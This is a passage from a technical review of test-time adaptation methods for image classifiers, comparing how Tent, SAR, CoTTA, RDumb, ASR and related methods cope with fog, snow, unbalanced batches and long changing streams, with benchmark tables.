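At full speed, replacing the statistics nearly doubled the number of correct labels in fog, while Tent was slightly worse than no adaptation. With twice as much time per batch, ETA was the best choice in snow, frost and fog. CMF needed four times as much time before its higher accuracy became an advantage.

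A second test reduced the value of a correct label the longer a user waited for it. Replaced statistics again did best among the methods in the table above if the value halved at 50 milliseconds, but ETA did best if it halved at one second. CMF, the most accurate method without time pressure, came first in only 29 of the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit.

A third test limited the extra time the model could spend on adaptation, after which it had to continue unchanged. With eight extra seconds, about a quarter of the time ordinary labelling of the images takes, ETA averaged 46.9%, close to its 48.4% without a limit. It adapted on only about 140 of the 781 batches. A system could therefore get most of the benefit by adapting briefly when the weather changes, as long as conditions then stay the same.

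With one extra second, however, ETA, Tent and CMF fell to 0.1% accuracy once they stopped adapting. They had discarded the stored training statistics and had processed too few batches to build reliable new ones. When Sreeram and colleagues let ETA keep the original statistics, its accuracy under the brightness corruption rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. A developer who tested only with unlimited time would have missed this flaw in how the software handled the statistics.

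## Experiments with small, unbalanced and mixed batches

The gains from test-time adaptation were measured on shuffled batches of 64 images in one kind of weather, and they depend on all three conditions. Niu and colleagues removed each condition in turn, giving the model one image at a time, then images sorted by category, then all 15 corruptions mixed together. All three situations can occur in use. A driver-assistance system can't wait for 64 frames before it labels the first, its frames don't arrive shuffled, and a server that labels pictures for many cars may receive pictures of fog and sunshine together.

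### How each condition distorts the statistics

A single image gives a poor estimate of a channel's mean and variance. Mixing in the training statistics helps, but Tent discards them. In Niu and colleagues' tests with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalized network dropped sharply when batches had fewer than eight images.

Images sorted by class cause a different error. Suppose a channel that responds to flat panels averages 3 in pictures of street signs and 1 in other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1. In a varied batch the mean is close to 1, so a sign produces an output of about (3 − 1)/1 = 2. If every picture in the batch shows a sign, the mean is 3 and the output is 0. The layer subtracts the evidence of a sign because all the images share it.

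When a batch mixes corruptions, their effects on the mean can cancel out. In the invented edge channel from earlier sections, fog lowers the mean from 2 to 1.2. If noise raises it to 2.8 and the batch is half foggy and half noisy, the overall mean is 2, the same as the stored clear-weather value. The edge of the foggy sign, with a value of 2, then gives an output of 0, as it does without adaptation.

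Group and layer normalization avoid all three problems, but Tent still updates γ and β using the entropy of the whole batch. If a batch contains only street signs, a model can lower its entropy by labelling every image "street sign", which is correct for that batch.

### Images in class order

In strict class order, a batch of 64 contains at most three categories, compared with about 62 in a shuffled batch. Niu and colleagues measured these accuracies at severity 5 in 2023:

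| Network and method | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization, unadapted | 16.8% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 59.0% |
| with Tent | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| with EATA | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization, unadapted | 40.4% | 47.4% | 33.6% | 69.2% |
| with Tent | 16.5% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 70.5% |
| with EATA | 32.2% | 32.0% | 39.8% | 66.7% |
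| with SAR | 23.9% | 45.3% | 50.1% | 71.9% |
| ViT-Base, layer normalization, unadapted | 15.8% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| with Tent | 7.7% | 12.0% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| with EATA | 56.5% | 55.4% | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| with SAR | 53.6% | 46.2% | 69.7% | 76.2% |

On the batch-normalized network, Tent and EATA fail even under the brightness corruption, which alone lowers accuracy only slightly. Sreeram and colleagues measured 57.6% accuracy for Tent in fog with shuffled images, on a ResNet-50 whose unadapted accuracy was nearly the same as this network's. The order of the images therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between a large gain and a near-total failure.

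Image order matters much less on the group-normalized network. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that Tent's accuracy on this network averages 25.1% over the 15 corruptions when the images are shuffled and each corruption is tested separately. The average is 22.0% when the images are in class order and 30.6% without adaptation. Tent therefore lowers this network's accuracy even under favourable conditions. This agrees with Nielen and colleagues' finding that a group-normalized ResNet-50 already labels a quarter of foggy images "geyser" before any update.

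Tent raises the transformer's accuracy by 22 points in fog but lowers it by 8 in snow and 14 in frost. Sreeram and colleagues tested a stronger ViT-Base, on which Tent collapsed in fog but lost only about two points in snow. Which weather triggers a collapse seems to depend on the model, so a successful test in one kind of weather does not establish that Tent is safe in another.

### Single images and mixed corruptions

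When Tent received one image at a time, its accuracy on the batch-normalized ResNet-50 was 0.2% in snow, frost and fog, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Results on the other two networks resembled those with images in class order. The group-normalized ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 1.4% in fog and 15.3% in snow, while the transformer's rose to 66.4% in fog and stayed near its unadapted 15.9% in snow.

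Test-time training with the rotation task worked on the batch-normalized network when it received images with Gaussian noise one at a time. The method makes 20 altered copies of each image, which form a small batch. On the transformer, its accuracy varied widely with the order of the images. MEMO and DDA process each image separately, so small, unbalanced or mixed batches don't change their results.

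For the mixed condition, Niu and colleagues combined all 15 versions of the 50,000 images into one stream of 750,000. They give only averages over the corruptions:

| Method | ResNet-50, batch norm., severity 5 | Severity 3 | ResNet-50, group norm., severity 5 | Severity 3 | ViT-Base, severity 5 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 39.7% | 30.6% | 54.0% | 29.9% | 53.8% |
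| Tent | 2.3% | 41.1% | 13.4% | 33.1% | 16.5% | 70.2% |
| EATA | 26.8% | 52.6% | 38.1% | 56.1% | 55.7% | 69.6% |
| SAR | – | – | 38.3% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 70.7% |

Severity matters as much as the mixing. On the transformer, Tent gained 16 points at severity 3 and lost 13 at severity 5. The stream is also 15 times as long as in the other tests, which gives a drifting model more time to fail. EATA performed well on all three networks, but its penalty against forgetting requires an operator to collect about 2,000 clean images beforehand.

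### How a collapse unfolds

To study collapse, Niu and colleagues recorded the labels and gradients of the group-normalized ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it to shuffled images with Gaussian noise. They did not trace a collapse in fog or snow, where the details may differ.

At severity 3, the gradients stayed within a stable range and the predicted labels remained varied. At severity 5, the gradients rose steeply, and the model gave more and more images the same label. The gradients then fell almost to zero, because the entropy gradient approaches zero for every category as one probability approaches 1. A collapsed model therefore receives almost no signal that could help it recover.

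Niu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by limiting the size of each gradient, but could not find a limit that worked well. In their tests on a transformer, a tight limit prevented both collapse and most of the learning, while the model still collapsed under a looser one. Suitable limits also differ between models and corruptions.

*Adapt in the Wild* traces the collapse inside the network with two measures. "Inequity" takes the average of a batch's features and classifies that average as if it were an image. If the model treats the categories evenly, the prediction for the average should be very uncertain. With p′ as the predicted probabilities and C as the number of categories,

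inequity = ln C − H(p′)

For 1,000 categories, this measure is 0 when all categories are equally likely and 6.9 when the model is certain of one. "Redundancy" measures how strongly the features rise and fall together. High redundancy leaves the network with less independent information for telling objects apart.

Inequity and redundancy were both higher at severity 5 than at severity 3 before adaptation began. Inequity then grew increasingly fast during the early updates, while redundancy stayed level until the collapse and then rose sharply. An operator could compute both without labels, so they might serve as an early warning.

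A further experiment suggests that the model's initial state helps cause the collapse. The researchers first took a few update steps that lowered inequity and redundancy on random batches, then ran Tent on noisy images in class order. Tent's accuracy was 2.6% without these steps, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. The later updates still used plain entropy minimization, so the improvement must come from the better starting point.

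### SAR

Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, adds three safeguards to entropy minimization. The first is an entropy filter like EATA's, which removes images whose prediction entropy is above 0.4 of the maximum. It misses some images with large gradients, since confident predictions can also produce them.

The second safeguard makes the model less sensitive to the harmful updates that remain. Instead of the entropy E(Θ) at the current parameters, SAR minimizes the highest entropy within a small distance ρ of them:

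minimize over Θ: max E(Θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Suppose two settings of the parameters both give an entropy of 0.5, but a small change can raise it to 0.6 at one setting and to 2 at the other. SAR's updates favor the first, which lies in a flat region. Finding the exact maximum entropy that a small change can produce would take too long, so SAR approximates it. It computes the gradient g, takes a temporary step uphill of ρg/‖g‖, and computes a second gradient there, which it then uses to update the original parameters. On 50,000 noisy images, SAR took 115 seconds and Tent took 110. The difference was small because SAR learned from only 12,710 of the images.

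SAR's third safeguard is to restore the model's original parameters if a moving average of the entropy falls too low, as it does when a model collapses.

Niu and colleagues added these parts one by one, with images in class order at severity 5:

| Parts in use | ResNet-50, group norm.: snow | Frost | Fog | ViT-Base: snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | 40.4% | 47.4% | 33.6% | 15.8% | 26.3% | 47.4% |
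| Entropy minimization | 17.9% | 25.5% | 2.6% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 69.6% |
| plus skipping uncertain images | 20.5% | 38.3% | 2.4% | 13.3% | 21.4% | 69.5% |
| plus flat minima | 23.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% | 19.7% | 22.1% | 69.4% |
| plus resets | 22.5% | 45.7% | 49.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 69.4% |

Skipping uncertain images did not help the group-normalized network in fog, as one would expect if the harmful images are ones that the network confidently classifies as geysers. Searching for flat minima raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 49.3%. On the transformer, neither safeguard prevented the collapse in snow and frost. SAR recovered only by resetting the model, which added 29 points in snow and 26 in frost.

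The reset did not help the group-normalized network in snow, possibly because the network lost accuracy without becoming confident enough to trigger it. In the main comparison, SAR reached 23.9% accuracy in snow, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points between runs, against 40.4% without adaptation. It was also about two points below the unadapted network in frost. With single images, SAR did slightly better than the unadapted network in snow but worse in fog (25.7% against 33.6%) and frost (44.7% against 47.3%). SAR's average over all 15 corruptions is higher than the unadapted average in both conditions, so the averages don't show these losses.

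### SAR²

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR to SAR² by adding penalties on inequity and redundancy. SAR² stores an average feature vector for each predicted category, updates it gradually as new images arrive, and applies the penalties to these averages. If it applied them to the current batch instead, it would push apart the features of images from the same class when images arrive in class order, and it would have nothing to compare when a batch contains a single image. SAR² starts updating the model only after at least 100 categories have appeared.

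| Condition and method, severity 5 | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group norm., class order: SAR | 23.9% | 45.3% | 50.1% |
| SAR² | 56.1% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, group norm., single images: SAR | 44.9% | 44.7% | 25.7% |
| SAR² | 58.9% | 56.6% | 63.4% |
| ViT-Base, class order: SAR | 53.6% | 46.2% | 69.7% |
| SAR² | 67.8% | 66.0% | 73.3% |
| ViT-Base, single images: SAR | 59.1% | 50.7% | 68.1% |
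| SAR² | 70.4% | 68.8% | 75.2% |

SAR² beats the unadapted model in every row, and its results vary by only a few tenths of a point between runs. Its highest accuracy under the brightness corruption was 73.9% on the ResNet-50 and 79.1% on the transformer, so clean accuracy is presumably at least that high. If so, when images arrived in class order, SAR² recovered at most 68% of the accuracy the ResNet-50 lost in fog, 47% in snow and 29% in frost. For the transformer, which started much lower in snow and frost, it recovered at most 82% in fog, 82% in snow and 75% in frost.

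With all corruptions mixed at severity 5, SAR² averaged 43.3% accuracy on the ResNet-50, five points more than SAR, and 61.2% on the transformer, four points more. SAR² takes about twice as long to run as Tent.

SAR²'s lead over other recent methods depends on the network. DeYO, a 2024 method that uses the shapes in an image to decide whether to learn from it, came within half a point of SAR² in all three kinds of weather on the transformer when images arrived in class order. On the group-normalized ResNet-50 in fog, DeYO reached 39.7%, 21 points below SAR².

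An older penalty discourages collapse by pushing the average prediction over a batch to be spread evenly across the categories. With 64 images and 1,000 categories, it also pushes individual predictions towards uncertainty. *Adapt in the Wild* compared it with the inequity penalty by adding each to Tent on the group-normalized ResNet-50, with shuffled images. Average accuracy rose from 25.1% with plain Tent to 38.2% with the older penalty and 48.9% with the inequity penalty. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 48.7% to 20.2% and 7.5%, respectively.

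### Several adapted copies of one model

Models with similarly low entropy can differ widely in accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on single images with zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

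The method adapts three copies of the normalization parameters at once, with the rest of the network shared, and combines their predictions. To stop the copies from all drifting the same way, a penalty keeps them different in their predictions, their parameters, or their input gradients (how their entropy responds to small changes in the input). Running three copies takes about three times as long as running one.

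With single foggy images, this worked well on the group-normalized ResNet-50. The version that separates the input gradients reached 58.9%, compared with 35.1% for DeYO and 33.6% without adaptation. In class order, the same network and weather gave very different results:

| Method, class order, severity 5 | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent | 1.0% | 21.2% |
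| DeYO | 1.0% | 41.7% |
| Three copies, no penalty | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| Three copies, predictions kept apart | 1.9% | 42.3% |
| Three copies, parameters kept apart | 4.3% | 42.5% |
| Three copies, input gradients kept apart | 15.8% | 43.3% |
| SAR | 35.3% | 35.9% |

Every version with three copies does better than SAR on average but much worse than the unadapted network in fog. All the copies start from the same parameters, so they presumably start with the same tendency to predict "geyser", which a vote among them can't correct. In the mixed condition, the best version scored 34.4% on this network, three points more than DeYO but almost four less than SAR. On the transformer, it scored 61.4%, compared with 57.8% for SAR.

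The two recent papers report different results for some of the older methods. On the fog test, *Adapt in the Wild* reports 39.7% for DeYO, while Shamsi and colleagues report 1.0%. For SAR in snow, the two papers report 23.9% and 42.9%, compared with 40.4% without adaptation. The papers' unadapted accuracies match, so the differences must come from the adaptation runs, perhaps from their settings or the order of the images. It is therefore unclear whether SAR generally harms this network in snow, but a method whose results can vary this much is hard to rely on.

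### Correlated images

Strict class order is an extreme case. On a real road, the mix of objects changes gradually, with mostly cars on a motorway and more pedestrians and bicycles in town. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such streams that labels images and separately chooses which ones to learn from.

When labelling an image, NOTE compares the image's channel means and variances with the stored ones and corrects the stored values only where the difference is too large to be due to chance. If a channel has L values in the image and a stored standard deviation of σ, its mean would typically vary by s = σ/√L. NOTE ignores differences of up to 4s and, for larger ones, shifts the stored mean towards the image's mean by the excess over 4s. It treats the variance in a similar way.

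In the invented edge channel, the stored mean is 2, the stored standard deviation is 1 and the mean in fog is 1.2. With 112 by 112 values, 4s is about 0.04, so the corrected mean is 1.24, close to the fog mean. In a late channel with the same statistics but only 7 by 7 values, 4s is 0.57 and the corrected mean is 1.77. The early layers can therefore adapt strongly to the fog, while the late layers, which carry more information about the object, stay closer to their training values. No other image affects the result, so a run of street signs can't remove the features that identify them.

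NOTE learns from a memory of 64 images. When the memory is full, an image with a less common predicted label replaces a random one with the most common label. After every 64 new images, NOTE uses the memory to update γ, β and the stored statistics, because the memory is far more varied than the last 64 images.

On CIFAR-10-C with correlated images, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points lower than the best earlier method. With shuffled images its error was 17.6%, compared with 17.8% for the best alternative, so its protection against correlated images didn't reduce accuracy there. However, Gong and colleagues built the new normalization layers into the network during its original training, so an operator who has only a finished model can't use the method in this form.

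### Irrelevant images

Cameras also record things outside the model's categories, such as an unfamiliar animal or a leaf on the lens. Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, mixed CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5 with an equal number of irrelevant ones and measured accuracy only on the relevant images. The results in fog were:

| Method | No irrelevant images | Photographs of other objects | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
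|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Statistics replaced | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 53.8% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 49.5% |
| EATA | 88.0% | 74.4% | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| SoTTA | 88.2% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 85.7% |

Replacing the statistics worked when photographs or digits were mixed in, but not when noise was, presumably because noise has very different channel averages. EATA, the best of the older methods in the table on a clean stream, lost the most accuracy. With random noise mixed in, it fell to 40.8% in snow and 42.6% in frost, while SoTTA stayed at 83.1% and 82.0%.

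Gong and colleagues observed that models are usually less confident about irrelevant images and often give many of them the same few labels. SoTTA therefore stores only images with high confidence and keeps the predicted labels in its memory balanced. It also searches for flat minima, as SAR does.

The parts of the method depend on each other. Selecting confident images without balancing the labels or seeking flat minima lowered average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from the unadapted model's 57.7% to 34.9%, even with no irrelevant images in the stream. Selecting by confidence alone probably reinforces whatever label the model already overuses. With random noise in the stream, balanced selection of confident images gave 58.9%, seeking flat minima alone gave 60.5%, and the full method gave 80.0%.

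The protection was weaker on ImageNet-C. SoTTA averaged 39.8% accuracy without irrelevant images and 39.0% with random noise, but only 27.9% when the extra images were photographs of other objects. That is still well above the unadapted 14.6%, but a street camera is most likely to record irrelevant images of this kind. The confidence threshold may also need tuning, since the paper uses 0.99 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.33 for ImageNet-C.

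### Malicious images

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, also showed that malicious images in a batch can change the predictions for the other, unaltered images. This is possible when a model pools statistics or updates across a batch, whereas a fixed model labels each image independently. A service that batches images from different users could therefore let one user's images change another's predictions. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to each image separately don't carry this risk.

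## Experiments with long streams of changing conditions

In most of the experiments so far, the model returned to its original parameters before each new corruption. In continual experiments, the model keeps its updated parameters from one corruption to the next and receives no signal when the corruption changes.

The usual sequence comes from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* and runs through the 15 corruptions at severity 5. The order is three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness and four digital faults. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images per corruption, so the model has already adapted to 70,000 noisy and blurred images when the snow images start. Maharana and colleagues' definition of continual adaptation excludes any reset.

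### How errors build up

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write each update as

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + dₙ + εₙ

where dₙ is the step that the true labels would have produced and εₙ is the error that the model's own wrong labels add. If these errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel out over time, but each update also changes the labels for the next one, so they tend to reinforce each other.

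In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced the process in a very small model, which sorts images described by two numbers into two categories, using one batch normalization layer and one linear layer. They rotated the data slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the categories. When the noise at right angles had a variance of 4, entropy minimization raised accuracy and kept it high. When the variance was 25, accuracy rose at first and then fell, because the model came to rely on the noisy direction. Large values in that direction allow very confident predictions but carry almost no information about the category.

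The parameters also grow during this process. But in a ResNet-50, the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so limiting the size of the parameters would have come too late.

### CoTTA

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* introduced a method called CoTTA to limit both the build-up of errors and forgetting. It uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, which both start with the original parameters. For each batch, CoTTA works as follows:

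1. The teacher predicts label probabilities for each image. If the original model is not confident about an image, the teacher instead labels 32 altered copies of it, with changes such as blur, noise, flips and different colours, and averages the results.
2. CoTTA outputs the teacher's most probable category as the label.
3. The student takes one gradient step to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.
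4. The teacher's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the student's parameters θ, by the rule θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, with α usually 0.999.
5. Each of the student's parameters returns to its original value with a small probability, 1% in the original tests.

In step 3, the student minimizes −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, where qₖ is the teacher's probability for category k and pₖ is the student's. The derivative with respect to the student's score for category k is pₖ − qₖ. If the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the step raises the student's first score, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The derivative is zero once the two agree, whereas Tent's updates continue until one category has all the probability.

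Step 4 makes the teacher an average over roughly the last thousand versions of the student, so a single bad batch barely affects it. Step 5 removes old errors by restoring parameters at random. If a parameter has a 1% chance of being restored at each update, it has a 37% chance of going 100 updates without being restored and less than a 1% chance of going 500. This protection lets CoTTA train all the parameters, not only γ and β.

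The table gives accuracy in the continual test, converted from the published error rates. In the third row, Tent resets whenever the corruption changes, which requires outside information about when the changes occur.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: snow | Frost | Fog | All 15 | CIFAR-100-C: snow | Frost | Fog | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 74.9% | 58.7% | 74.0% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
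| Statistics replaced | 82.7% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| Tent, reset at each change | 84.1% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 81.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Tent, continual | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 79.3% | 41.6% | 36.3% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| CoTTA | 85.2% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 67.2% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 67.5% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent was initially 3 to 8 points more accurate than replaced statistics in the three kinds of noise, but it was 3 points less accurate by the time it reached fog. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 21 points less accurate in fog than the unadapted model, and on the last corruption, JPEG compression, its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 58.8% without adaptation. Replaced statistics did not decline in this way because the method computes new values for every batch and keeps nothing from earlier ones.

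CoTTA was the most accurate method in every weather condition, by a modest margin. In CIFAR-10-C frost, it gained 27 points over the unadapted model, compared with 24 from replacing the statistics alone. CoTTA reached 92.5% under the brightness corruption, so clean accuracy is presumably at least that high. If so, CoTTA recovered at most 59% of the loss in snow, 80% in frost and 74% in fog. On ImageNet-C, the share recovered was lowest in frost, but the frost in CIFAR-10-C is much thinner.

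In fog, the averaged teacher raised accuracy from Tent's 81.4% to 85.7%. Adding the altered copies lowered it to 85.3%, and adding random restoration raised it to 87.6%. In snow and frost, restoration added about two points and the altered copies added less than one.

Tent did worse when severity changed gradually. On a CIFAR-10-C stream where severity rose from 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before each change of corruption, its average accuracy was 69.3%, below the 75.2% of the unadapted model. CoTTA reached 89.6%. This stream has nine severity steps per corruption instead of one, so it was probably also much longer, which gave Tent more time to drift. On ImageNet-C, averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, accuracy was 37.0% with CoTTA, 33.5% with Tent, 27.9% with replaced statistics and 17.6% without adaptation. The paper also tests CoTTA on driving scenes in real weather.

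### A memory of recent images, and averaged weights

RoTTA, from *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), is meant for streams in which both the weather and the mix of objects change. Like NOTE, it learns from a memory of past images with a balanced set of predicted labels. It also selects which images to keep based on their age and the uncertainty of their predictions. At regular intervals, a student model learns from the stored images to match an averaged teacher, with less weight on older images. RoTTA trains only γ and β, and replaces each batch's statistics with a moving average.

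The memory makes the updates more balanced but less current. If fog changes to snow, RoTTA continues to learn from foggy images until snowy ones have replaced them in the memory. *BP-TTA* (2026) identifies this delay as a weakness when conditions change often. Its method starts with the incoming batch and replaces surplus images of the most common categories with stored images of rarer ones.

ROID, a method from 2024, has no memory of images. After each update it averages the adapted parameters with the original ones:

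θ ← mθ + (1 − m)θ₀

If m were 0.99, for example, the effect of any one update would halve about every 69 steps. ROID therefore gradually loses the effects of both harmful and useful updates. CMF, which did well on single corruptions, uses the same idea but also lets the reference parameters θ₀ move towards the adapted ones.

### A stream of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues suspected that the standard sequence was too short to reveal a slow collapse. The version of ImageNet-C with all 50,000 images per corruption has 750,000 in total. Each run of their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. The corruptions in CCC also blend into one another.

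To build it, they divided the severity scale from 0 to 5 into steps of 0.25 and applied two corruptions to each image, for instance fog followed by snow. Each corruption has 21 severity levels, so a pair has 441 combinations. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of every pair, 463 million images in all.

A program uses these measurements to hold the difficulty steady. A transition might begin with pure fog and end with pure snow, with each step either reducing the fog or increasing the snow by 0.25. The program chooses the path that keeps the unadapted model's accuracy closest to a target: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. A transition on CCC-Medium averages 34 steps, or 34,000 to 170,000 images depending on the step length. The program then picks another corruption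 and repeats the process.

Because the difficulty is nearly constant, a long decline in accuracy must come from changes in the model. But the published scores are averages over whole runs and don't show how the methods did in fog or snow. The table gives these averages for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64.

| Method | ImageNet-C sequence (750,000 images) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
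| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Statistics replaced | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods that learn from their own predictions ended with lower accuracy than the unadapted model at all three levels of difficulty. ETA also ended below the unadapted model on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard, although it had seemed perfectly stable on the shorter sequence. EATA, which adds a penalty against forgetting, was the only older learning method that stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50 throughout. With a ViT-Base, however, EATA reached only 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

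### Why periodic resets did so well

RDumb is ETA, except that it resets the model to its original parameters after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It scored 50.2% on the ViT-Base on which EATA failed.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. In Press and colleagues' tests on four corruptions outside the main 15, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset every 1,000 updates therefore causes a short period of poor predictions but ends each run before accuracy falls far. Press and colleagues found that EATA adapted more slowly than ETA because EATA's penalty restrains every update, including the useful early ones.

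The exact reset interval mattered little between 500 and 2,000 updates. On repeated sequences of the four extra corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with 125. RDumb can also do worse than no adaptation. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried, scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

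### What a reset costs

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on CCC-Hard. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, while the rest lowered it by an average of 11.6 points. Averaged over all resets, accuracy fell by about two points in the short term, though resetting avoids collapse later.

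After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy, which is a fifth of the time until the next reset. At 64 images per batch, that is about 13,700 images, or nearly eight minutes of video at 30 frames a second. A driver-assistance system would be noticeably less reliable during that period, even if the weather had not changed.

Full resets can also limit how much the model benefits when old conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four very damaging corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy alone rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last. With a full reset every 1,000 updates, it was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. The difference was smaller when averaged over all 20 passes, at 37.2% with resets and 38.0% without.

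Resetting at fixed intervals can also suit a benchmark better than real weather. In one CCC-Hard run with regularly timed corruptions, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When Lim and colleagues gave the corruptions random durations, the resets lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

### Resetting only when necessary

Lim and colleagues' method, ASR, resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories. It averages the scores over the batch, converts the average into probabilities p̂, and computes

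C = Σ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ

which is the entropy with its sign reversed, so a higher value means less variety. A reset follows when C exceeds its own moving average. Because the last layer of the network is linear, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average features. C is therefore the "inequity" measure from *Adapt in the Wild* minus a constant, and two research groups have arrived at the same warning sign for collapse.

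ASR resets only the layers nearest the output, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. It resets more layers the further C rises above its average. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most in earlier conditions back towards their past averages.

| Method, ResNet-50 | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| RoTTA (2023) | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
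| CMF (2024) | 49.3% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

If the network's clean accuracy is about 76%, ROID with ASR recovers 42% of the lost accuracy on CCC-Easy, 44% on CCC-Medium and 28% on CCC-Hard. The contrast between ROID and CMF on CCC-Hard suggests that the original parameters protect a model best when they stay fixed. RoTTA did poorly on all three despite its balanced memory.

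Harmful resets were almost as common with ASR (38%), but they lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and it took 32 batches to recover. When Lim and colleagues replaced the partial resets with full ones, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell from 21.4% to 16.0%. Most of ASR's lead is on this hardest stream, and Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a small held-out part of CCC-Hard, which may have helped. ASR is also slower than ROID, taking 0.20 seconds per batch compared with 0.125.

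*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tested a simpler trigger, fully resetting the model whenever prediction entropy departs sharply from its recent average. On CCC-Medium runs of one million images, average accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for resets at fixed intervals. Nearly all the benefit came when the corruptions changed quickly. Moving all parameters only partway back to their original values gave no gain on average. The study adds only modest support for well-timed resets because it is small, has a single author, and gives the improvement as 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another.

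### Freezing the teacher

Sójka and colleagues asked why averaged teachers fail to prevent collapse. If each update gives the teacher's previous parameters a weight of β, the original model's share of the teacher after n updates is βⁿ. With the usual β of 0.999 and batches of 64, one pass through the CIFAR-10-C sequence takes about 2,340 updates and reduces that share to 10%. After two passes it is below 1%, and the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, which averaging has delayed but not removed.

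The proposed remedy is to set β to 1, which keeps the teacher fixed. The student still learns because it has to match the teacher's predictions across differently altered copies of an image. It usually became more accurate than the teacher. Tests of the change used sequences repeated 20 times and a CCC-Medium run. AdaContrast, one of the methods in the table, trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images.

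| Method, batches of 64 | CIFAR-10-C, 20 times | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Statistics replaced | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| AdaContrast | 81.8% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| with frozen teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 23.6% |
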